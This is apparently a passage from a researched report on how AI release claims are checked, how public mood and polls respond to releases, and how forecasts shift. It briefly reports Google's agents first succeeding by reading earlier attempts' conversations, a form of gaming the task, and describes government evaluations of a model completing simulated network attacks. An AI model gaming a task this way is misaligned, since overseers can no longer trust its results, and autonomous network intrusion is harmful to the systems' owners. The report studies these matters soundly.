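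Running the code can take more computing power than an outside checker has. Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long, and the mathematician it asked to examine the proof ran out of memory trying to check it on his own machine. He checked it successfully after Anthropic gave him access to a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

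The October claims have therefore held up well, and specialists in checking proofs by computer accept the main point. Ten days after the release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems". Their concern was that a rush to put all of mathematics into Lean could do lasting damage if done badly.

GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two of 68 problems, on *FrontierMath Erdős*, a harder independent test. Adamczewski and Bloom chose the problems for interest and difficulty from the 652 still open on Bloom's site in August 2026. An AI system has to settle each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 9%, which came from a different model and a much broader set of problems. The benchmark includes only problems left unsolved after mathematicians and several AI companies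 had worked through the list, so even two solutions would have been news a year earlier.

### An operating system for $916

At its developer conference in May 2026, Google launched the model Gemini 3.5 Flash and Antigravity 2.0, an app for running teams of AI agents. To demonstrate the two together, Google (2026) announced that agents had built a working operating system, the basic software that runs a computer, "from a single prompt" for $916.92. The team of 93 subagents made 15,314 calls to the model. The finished system could run a version of Doom, a 1993 shooting game that programmers often run to show that a machine works.

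Google's own post included important qualifications. The instructions to the agents came to "many thousands of lines". The system lacked many features of a modern one, including sandboxing, which stops one program from interfering with the rest of the computer. The agents first succeeded suspiciously fast because they were reading conversations from earlier attempts, which Google's team had forgotten to clear. The team added safeguards against cheating and started again.

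Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, who study how to evaluate AI systems, called the single-prompt claim misleading. Google didn't say how many attempts it had taken to write those thousands of lines, or whether anyone had restarted, approved or repaired anything during the final run. It also didn't check whether the agents had copied existing code, even though simple operating systems are a common student project and many are online. Google published a short video but not the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders cannot test the claim. The $916.92 seems to leave out the earlier attempts and the time Google's engineers spent on the instructions.

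The reviewers praised Google for publishing the cost, which many similar demonstrations leave out. They also concluded that the project added to growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck or confused. A reader objected in the comments that this didn't follow, since the reviewers had just explained why nobody could evaluate the project. The objection is fair for this one run, because Google's system included a routine for restarting agents that stopped making progress, and its post does not say how often the system used it. But the reviewers were also relying on other long-running projects, and their broader conclusion is now well supported. Google also offered the same agent-team feature to customers on its $200-a-month plan, so outsiders could at least try it on their own projects.

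### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software weaknesses. It withheld the model from general release but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing to secure their own systems. Sceptics suspected exaggeration, and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe.

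The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

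The institute acknowledged that the simulated network was an easier target than most real ones, because no defenders were watching it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but that the model's performance against strong defences was unclear.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined public results from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a weakness, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The sceptics had been partly right, because some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5.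 Other comparisons used benchmarks where both models already scored near the maximum.

Epoch AI was less sure about the new model's ability to find weaknesses. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. This is weaker evidence for Anthropic than it looks, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits to pay for searching. Suppose a company finds 100 flaws a month, then triples its spending and finds 362. If flaws found rise in line with spending, the company would have found 300 with the old model, so the new model would be responsible for only about a fifth more. Nobody outside the companies knows how much extra they spent, and searching harder usually brings diminishing returns, so the new model's share of the increase is unknown.

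Users' reports also differed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools had. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so it may not be typical. Epoch AI thought the main practical gains in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. Both save time for the people who review the reports.

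The evidence on exploiting weaknesses, meanwhile, had grown stronger. In the institute's first evaluation, Mythos Preview could not complete an attack on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of systems that run industrial equipment. The institute later reported that the version Anthropic had given to Project Glasswing's partners finished it in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Epoch AI concluded that the Mythos models' hacking abilities were not just "hype". It thought that if they became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

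### Studies that test outdated models

Academic research often makes the opposite mistake and understates what AI can do. By the time researchers in medicine, law or education have tested a model, written up the results and waited months for publication, companies may have released a better one. A headline such as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" may describe a cheap model from two years earlier.

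In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) tried to measure how far the models tested in academic papers lag behind the best ones available. They searched a large database of papers for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, found 112,303 records, and kept 18,574 that evaluated a model. They then compared each tested model with the strongest one available to the public at the time of testing, using an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150.

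Among the 12,668 papers that could be compared this way, the median model was 10.45 points behind the best one available. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, are 7.9 points apart. The gap has been growing by about four points a year. Part of the gap comes from using old models, and part from testing a company's cheaper model when a stronger one was available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o.

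The size of the gap is uncertain, because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor examined gave the date of the tests. They had to estimate the date for the rest. If they assumed too late a date, they would have compared the model with a stronger rival than the researchers could have used. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. Researchers who record their dates may also choose models more carefully, so the true figure for the whole literature is probably between the two. Both figures leave out the months between testing and publication, so the gap is larger by the time someone reads the paper.

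Test results depend on the settings as well as the model, but only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models, and 2.2% of abstracts, disclosed whether the researchers had switched the reasoning on. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of nine hypothetical choices that each preserve 90% of a model's ability. Together they would preserve 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Real settings affect one another, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a test can miss most of a model's ability without any single bad decision.

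Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they checked drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested, and this has become more common over time. Doctors and journalists may read only the abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist that asks researchers to report the exact model, date and settings, and they want journals and funders to enforce it. They also suggest that funders pay for access to the best models, which would help if cost is one reason researchers choose cheap ones.

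The audit doesn't show that the conclusions of these papers are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments with newer models, and they write that a study isn't wrong just because its model is behind the frontier. Some failures may persist in the best models, and a newer model would have little room to improve on a task that an old one could already do well. A study of a cheap model can also be the right one for a hospital that plans to use that model. But it is a mistake to treat results from older or cheaper models as a limit on what AI can do.

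### Why some checks take much longer

Bloom could refute Weil's claim within hours because it concerned specific problems on a list Bloom kept. Martínez needed little from OpenAI because data on bar exam takers were available elsewhere. Google's claim about its operating system was just as specific, but outsiders couldn't check it without the prompt, code and logs. Companies therefore largely decide whether anyone can test their claims. A claim without supporting material deserves less trust than one that comes with Lean code, even if both turn out to be true.

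Lean can determine within hours whether a long proof is correct, given a clear statement of the theorem and a big enough computer. It can't establish whether the theorem matters or who deserves credit for it, and it doesn't help anyone understand the proof. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical training now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. If such a paper has no Lean code, somebody has to spend days finding out whether it contains anything worthwhile, and few mathematicians will volunteer.

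Hacking claims can also be checked quickly, because an attack either gets into the system or doesn't. An essay in Marcus's newsletter, *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, warns against treating success in mathematics as a sign of general brilliance, because mathematics and coding suit language models unusually well. It says better evidence of general ability would be a model that directly earned or saved large amounts of money for the kinds of companies the AI firms want as customers. The warning is reasonable, since the verified results come mostly from fields where a computer can mark the answer, the advantage Kahn saw in coding. That isn't evidence that the models are poor at everything else.

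Nobody can settle a claim about usefulness in a few hours. To check one about Mythos Preview, investigators would have to know what companies spent, what older tools would have found with the same money, and whether the flaws were worth fixing. Organisations also take time to record flaws publicly after finding them, so the figures for April were still incomplete in June. Epoch AI published its review on 11 June, two days after Anthropic released the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5.

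## Does public mood rise and fall after a release?

Epoch AI took two months to assess Claude Mythos Preview, but people begin posting their opinions of a new model within minutes. Researchers have collected millions of these posts to see how mood changes after a launch. Pollsters also survey representative samples of the public about AI, though usually only once a year. If each release followed Gartner's curve, both the posts and the polls should show a surge of enthusiasm, a collapse and a recovery.

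### Who spoke first about ChatGPT

Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, collected 3.8 million tweets mentioning ChatGPT, written by about 1.6 million people between its release on 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023. GPT-4o mini, a newer language model, labelled each tweet as positive, neutral or negative towards ChatGPT, and agreed with a human reader on 87% of a sample of 500. It also inferred users' countries and occupations from their profiles where it could, identifying an occupation for about three users in ten. The researchers then used O\*NET, the American database behind the exposure scores of 2023, to rate how much writing, programming and mathematics each occupation involves.

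Even in those first two months, only 31% of the tweets were positive, while 51% were neutral. Programmers, web developers and statisticians were among the first to join in. People in writing-heavy jobs tended to join later and were less likely to be positive, while people in mathematical jobs were more likely to be. On 10 December one user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, which drew a lot of criticism from authors, editors and art directors.

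The discussion grew more critical over the weeks. Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that this was mainly because more sceptical people joined it, not because the early enthusiasts changed their minds.

Suppose 60% of programmers and 20% of writers like a new chatbot, and nobody's opinion changes. Only who posts about it varies.

| | Programmers posting | Writers posting | Share of all posters who like it |
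|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 80 | 20 | 52% |
| Week 4 | 40 | 160 | 28% |
| Week 8 | 40 | 10 | 52% |

A chart of the last column would show a collapse and a full recovery. The average can even fall while both groups come to like the product more. If 65% of programmers and 25% of writers liked the chatbot by week 4, that week's average would be 33%, still far below where it started.

The evidence that the arrival of sceptics lowered the mood around ChatGPT is weaker than the study's conclusion suggests. The researchers gave each user a single average score and found that people who started tweeting later had slightly lower scores. An average hides changes of mind, because someone who loved ChatGPT in December and hated it in January would count as lukewarm. Late joiners were also reacting to different news, including Microsoft's interest in OpenAI and plans for a paid version. Across countries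 the pattern was reversed, with users in more individualistic countries joining earlier but being more negative. The arrival of sceptics probably explains part of the change, but we can't tell how much from this study.

Twitter users are not typical of any country's population. Rauchfleisch and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because they wanted to study people with a professional interest in the technology. The data also end six weeks before GPT-4's release, so they cover only one launch.

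### Thirty-five releases on Reddit

The best source for comparing public mood across releases is *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), which analyzes 668,063 posts written between October 2022 and December 2025 in 20 Reddit communities about AI products. The researchers used a language model to identify which AI models each post mentioned, classify the writer's attitude and sort the posts by theme.

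For each of 35 releases, the researchers compared posts from equally long periods before and after the launch. They based the length on how often each company released models, so it was 46 days for OpenAI, 55 for Anthropic and 25 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. They left out posts that also mentioned another company's models.

Across the whole dataset of Reddit posts, 38% were negative and 20% positive. Mood changed statistically significantly after only 17 of the 35 releases, and some of the changes were small. After GPT-4, for instance, the share of negative posts fell by 3.6 percentage points, while the share of positive posts hardly changed. The table gives the changes for five releases in percentage points.

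| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts | Main reason, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | −1.8 | +1.6 | OpenAI had shown features that people couldn't use yet |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Demand exceeded capacity |
| Claude 4, May 2025 | +5.3 | −10.5 | It came with a tool that suited programmers' work |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | −3.5 | +10.3 | OpenAI forced users to switch |
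| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | +3.1 | −4.3 | Anger about GPT-5 faded |

OpenAI had introduced GPT-4o with demonstrations of a model that could talk in real time, handle interruptions and see through a phone's camera. Most of these features were missing or limited on launch day. Posts about an "expectation gap", a mismatch between what people expected and what they got, rose by 19.4 points, the largest increase for any theme in the study. Yet the change in overall mood was too small to distinguish from chance. These findings are compatible, because people who ask every day when they will get the camera feature are complaining, but they also want the product.

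GPT-5 had the worst reception of any OpenAI release in the study. Complaints about declining performance rose by 9.3 points, complaints that the model fell short of its hype rose by 8.8, and complaints about removed features rose by 6.8. The share of negative posts fell after GPT-5.1 came out in November, but by less than half as much as it had risen after GPT-5. Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe this as a partial recovery that came from fewer complaints about the August release, with little new enthusiasm.

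Claude 4 had the most favourable shift in public mood of all 35 releases. Anthropic made Claude Code, its coding agent, generally available at the same time, after a limited preview. The researchers found that Claude Code was mentioned in 64 of the 100 posts they read from themes that grew after the release, compared with 13 of the 100 from themes that shrank. So people were partly reacting to a product they could use at work that day. Complaints about prices and usage limits still rose.

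Among releases with enough earlier posts for a comparison, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had the largest swing towards negative posts. Many users praised its engineering and low price, but many more ran into error messages, and some objected when it refused to discuss politically sensitive subjects. The number of posts about DeepSeek's models rose from 119 in the 25 days before the launch to 2,253 in the 25 days after. Because a handful of enthusiasts wrote the earlier posts and a much larger crowd wrote the later ones, the 16-point rise in the share of negative posts may involve very few people who changed their minds.

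The comparison also can't separate the effect of a release from that of other events in the same weeks. The share of negative posts about Anthropic's models rose by 6.4 points after Claude 4.1 in August 2025, but that period included a fault that Anthropic acknowledged and new weekly limits that it had announced before the release. After Claude 4.5, the share fell by 7.7 points. A chart of Claude's year would look like a small hype cycle, even though the fault and the new limits explain much of the dip in mood.

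### How far to trust the Reddit figures

The figures for themes are probably less reliable than those for mood. The software split the posts into 365 batches and checked each post only against the themes it had found in that batch. After Claude 4, two themes about coding rose from zero, although people had already been discussing Claude Code on the same forums. Some of that rise must have occurred because the software had only just started looking for those themes. The same problem could affect the 19.4-point figure for GPT-4o, though the posts the researchers quote leave little doubt that the complaint was common.

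The software's mood labels matched the majority view of three human readers on 82% of a test sample. It was worst at recognising praise, and the readers disagreed with about a third of its positive labels. These errors affect measurements of mood at any one time more than measurements of how mood changed, because the software makes the same mistakes before and after a release. The significance tests treat every post as independent, although the same people post repeatedly, so some of the 17 significant changes may be less certain than they look.

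Reddit's AI communities attract keen, technically skilled users, and AI may have written some of their posts. The researchers checked whether Anthropic did well because its fans dominate the forums about Claude, but posts about Anthropic's models were more negative on those forums (37%) than elsewhere (29%).

The long-run trends are another reason not to treat public mood as a measure of model quality. Between late 2022 and late 2025, the negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% to 46%, even though the models became far more capable. Over roughly the last two of those years, the negative share for Anthropic's models fell from 49% to 27%. OpenAI's audience grew enormously over the three years, and newer users may have been harder to impress than the hobbyists of 2022. They may also have relied on the product more and so had more to complain about. The study can't separate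 these explanations because it doesn't follow individual users.

### The #Keep4o protest

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) looks more closely at the GPT-5 backlash, using 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and classified every post. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% described an attachment to it, often as a friend or a source of comfort. Some posts described both, and more than half described neither.

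Many protesters objected to losing the choice itself. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% against 15%), but no more likely to express grief. Lai suggests that the sense of coercion turned private annoyance into a collective protest. The strongest support comes from posts with words such as "forced", about half of which also mentioned rights. But there were only 31 of these posts, and the two measures overlap in meaning, since a person who writes that a company forced them to switch is already close to complaining about rights.

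The 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag for longer and found 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, an average of about ten each. These accounts are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. The posts are evidence of why some people were so upset, but not of how common the feeling was.

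In Wu's data, posting jumped in August, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, but peaked in February 2026, when the company retired the model from ChatGPT for good. OpenAI had given about two weeks' notice of the retirement, and there was no launch as large as GPT-5's to disappoint people. The protesters were mostly defending a model they already liked, so inflated hopes for a new one explain little of their anger.

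### What the polls show

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked US adults almost every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The last column of the table lists some of the main releases since the previous survey.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Releases since the previous survey |
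|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | ChatGPT |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | GPT-4o, Claude 3 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | o1, DeepSeek R1, Claude 4 |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Mythos Preview |

Concern jumped once, by 14 points, between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. ChatGPT had been available for 12 days when the December survey began, and concern was almost the same as a year earlier. It rose later, as AI became a regular subject in the news. GPT-4 came out during those months, but so did Microsoft's and Google's chatbots, the open letter calling for a pause and the headlines about 300 million jobs, so the survey results don't show whether any one release caused the rise.

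Since then, concern has moved by no more than two points between surveys, about the size of the sampling error. GPT-5's launch raised the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models on Reddit by ten points in under seven weeks, but it had no visible effect on a national survey ten months later. Either the backlash never reached most of the public or it had faded by then.

The total has held steady, but young adults have become more concerned about AI. Since 2021, the share of adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited has risen from 31% to 55%, while the share who are more excited has fallen from 25% to 11%, according to TechRadar. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that their concern has kept rising. Among all adults, 71% now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

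Other polls have found a sharp turn against AI in the past year. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that attitudes worsened after a period of improvement, even though people now consider themselves better informed. In that poll, conducted with Bentley University, nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor. Among workers, 27% now worry that technology will make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

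These results are compatible with Pew's flat trend because the questions differ. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is very worried now would give Pew the same answer both times, but might answer a question about harm differently.

In both Quinnipiac surveys, 21% of people said AI affected their daily lives "a lot", and the share who said it had no effect rose slightly (Quinnipiac University, 2026). So people came to expect more harm from AI without noticing a bigger effect on their own lives. News about layoffs, or other people's opinions, may have influenced them more than trying a new model did. GPT-5, the winter's coding agents and the layoffs at Block all came in the year between the two surveys, so the surveys can't separate their effects.

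Politics also affects how people feel about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a September 2026 poll in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. A new model reaches both parties on the same day, so a release alone can't explain that gap.

### Use and worry rising together

Americans have become more worried about AI while using it more. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports on a May survey by Elon University in which 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. 69% of adults said AI would weaken bonds between people, and 64% thought it would undermine their sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. Half of the users said they felt lazy at least some of the time when using a chatbot, though most also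 described good experiences, such as learning something new.

Estimates of AI use vary widely. Surveys differ in their questions and samples, and people often don't recognise that a product contains AI. Pew's figures, reported by The Next Web (2026), imply that only 49% of adults use chatbots and that 60% of non-users say they aren't interested. YouGov (2026) found in mid-February that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly, and that 58% trusted it little or not at all.

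Americans are also gloomier about AI than people in much of the world. Gallup found more optimism than concern across 37 countries, but high levels of worry in the West (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). A Pew survey of 37 countries, published the same month, found a mixture of concern and excitement (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Both results can be right, because a person can expect AI to improve medicine and education and still expect it to eliminate jobs.

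### Concern is different from disappointment

Reddit's response to GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 comes closest to Gartner's curve, as mood dropped and then partly recovered three months later. But the initial surge is missing, since positive posts became less common after GPT-5's launch. A 46-day average could have hidden a day or two of delight, although Claude 4's improvement was large enough to show up over 55 days. In Pew's surveys, excitement was highest in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and has never surged.

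The worry in these polls also differs from the disappointment on Gartner's chart. Most of the worried Americans seem to expect AI to do a great deal, including taking their jobs. In October 2026, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), and people who say that are unlikely to think progress has stalled. Public expectations of what AI will do may well have risen as public enthusiasm fell.

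Posts on Reddit and X show reactions quickly, but only from people who choose to post. The polls represent the whole adult population but are too infrequent to detect a change in mood that lasts a few weeks. To find out whether a release changes public opinion, pollsters would have to interview the same people shortly before and after it, and ask separately what they expect the model to do and how they feel about it.

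## Do releases change expert forecasts and market prices?

Forecasters and investors revise their views of AI far more often than pollsters survey the public. Forecasters date their published predictions, so anyone can compare those made before and after a release, and bond and share prices change every trading day.

### Metaculus and the AI researchers

The website Metaculus combines volunteers' forecasts of future events. More than 1,900 people have answered its main question about AI timelines. They predict when somebody will first announce a single AI system that can control robots, do well on tests of knowledge, and pass a tough Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human. The usual summary of their forecasts is the median, the date by which they collectively see a 50% chance of such an announcement.

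After GPT-4's release, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was October 2031, compared with mid-2057 a year earlier (The Decoder, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*). Ten days after the launch, Leong (2023) wondered in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* whether this was the "fire alarm" for AGI.

GPT-4 can explain only part of that 25-year shift. In their study of bond prices, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025, last revised July 2026) also looked at a Metaculus question on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. The probability rose steeply from January to June 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and again after its release. The median may also have moved because new forecasters joined, much as the average mood of tweets about ChatGPT probably fell because sceptics began tweeting about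 it.

Later releases had little lasting effect on the median forecast for AGI. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the median was July 2031 at the start of 2025. That was only three months earlier than after GPT-4's release, although GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had come out since. Over the next year, with more major releases than ever, the median moved later, to November 2033.

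Andrews and Farboodi compared the Metaculus median date about three weeks before and three weeks after 30 major releases. It moved earlier for 17 of them and later for 13. A fair coin tossed 30 times would land heads 17 or more times in about three out of ten trials, so a release seems hardly more likely to move the date earlier than later.

AI researchers also came to expect AGI sooner. In summer 2022 and again in autumn 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. According to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for automating all labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

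Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap between the two answers suggests that many respondents had no firm view of either date. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as they changed between the surveys. But AI Impacts asked the same questions both times, so the direction of the change is more believable than the dates. As of early 2026 nobody had run a newer survey on this scale, so there is no comparable record of how researchers reacted to reasoning models or coding agents.

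### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, has kept unusually good records of how its members' forecasts changed. Its best-known member is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and then improve very quickly.

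For these forecasters, 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 50% after that or never. The most likely year would be 2027, but the median would be the end of 2029. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that *The Guardian* and other outlets had exaggerated the delay by comparing its old most likely year with its new medians.

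The table shows when Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland expected AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) | Lifland had underestimated progress on benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland: probably faster progress, including GPT-4 |
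| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: gaps between benchmarks and real work; Lifland: a new forecasting model |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Lifland: results from a rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding agents |
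| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (all authors) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (all authors) | A report on progress inside Anthropic |

GPT-4's release did not change Kokotajlo's median. He had joined OpenAI in 2022, the year GPT-4 finished training, so he probably learned little from its release. He later moved his median to the end of 2029, in the month GPT-5 launched. He credited the change to a conversation with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who had written about how GPT-5 changed Greenblatt's own forecast.

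Expert timelines lengthened in 2025 for several reasons. *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI Futures Project's previous model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Wiblin attributes the wider change of mood to disappointed hopes. In early 2025 many people hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would also become good at messier tasks, such as booking a flight, but that mostly didn't happen. Analysts also estimated that over two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from letting them think for longer, which is expensive to repeat.

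Wiblin recorded this explanation on 29 January 2026. In his July follow-up, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he called it possibly "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". Programmers had already changed their minds about agents after using Claude Opus 4.5, and he now thought longer thinking had mattered less than people had believed. He also noted that Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks had risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than before. Forecasters had therefore become more pessimistic during one of the fastest periods of measured progress.

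AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, explicitly used new models as evidence. It relied on tests by METR, a non-profit that measures the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of software task, judged by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete half the time. With Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 included, Kokotajlo estimated that the horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he also relaxed his requirement for automating coding, from reliably doing tasks that take a person three years to reliably doing tasks that take one year. In a simple extrapolation at four months per doubling, that change alone brings the forecast date for automating coding forward by about six months.

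Such dates depend heavily on assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures model has 33 parameters, and that changing one of them could move the forecast date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. This parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two other methods the group had added by August to forecast when coding will be automated. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other starts from Kokotajlo's estimate that AI made programmers at these companies twice as fast. He assumed that the gain, meaning the speed multiple minus 1, would double every five months, and that coding would be fully automated once programmers were 20 times as fast. Going from a gain of 1 to 19 takes about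 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, and the forecasts hardly changed. Lifland's median was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance to dates before June 2027 and another 10% to dates after October 2070.

The sharpest change came in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune") reports that the combined benchmark score of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, although different assumptions about test difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. It also guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the current increase. If so, AI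 was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% in even the group's most aggressive forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Before this, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of that before 2029.

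The revision has weak points. METR described its 80% figure as a guess, and it removed from the public version its evidence that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and could not determine why their own model had been wrong. But simply extrapolating recent trends, with no further acceleration, gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on the guess.

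Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 the day before, but the group named the METR report as its biggest single influence. Others also revised their timelines because of the report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among them the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, a prominent doubter in 2025 who now expects superintelligence by 2030, but Mowshowitz also found many remaining sceptics.

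### Why AI news might move interest rates

Bond investors, unlike Metaculus forecasters, bet money on their forecasts. A government bond promises fixed payments, and its yield is the annual return to someone who buys it today. An investor who pays $64.39 for a promise of $100 in ten years earns 4.5% a year. If the price rises to $65.01, the yield falls to 4.4%.

In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that investors who took AGI seriously would demand higher yields. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer more to attract their money. If they fear that AI will kill everyone, they also have less reason to save, because they may not live to spend it. Uncertainty pushes the other way, since people who can't tell how rich they'll be tend to save more in case things go badly. A simplified version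 of the theory is:

long-term real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of catastrophe + 2 × expected growth − allowance for uncertainty

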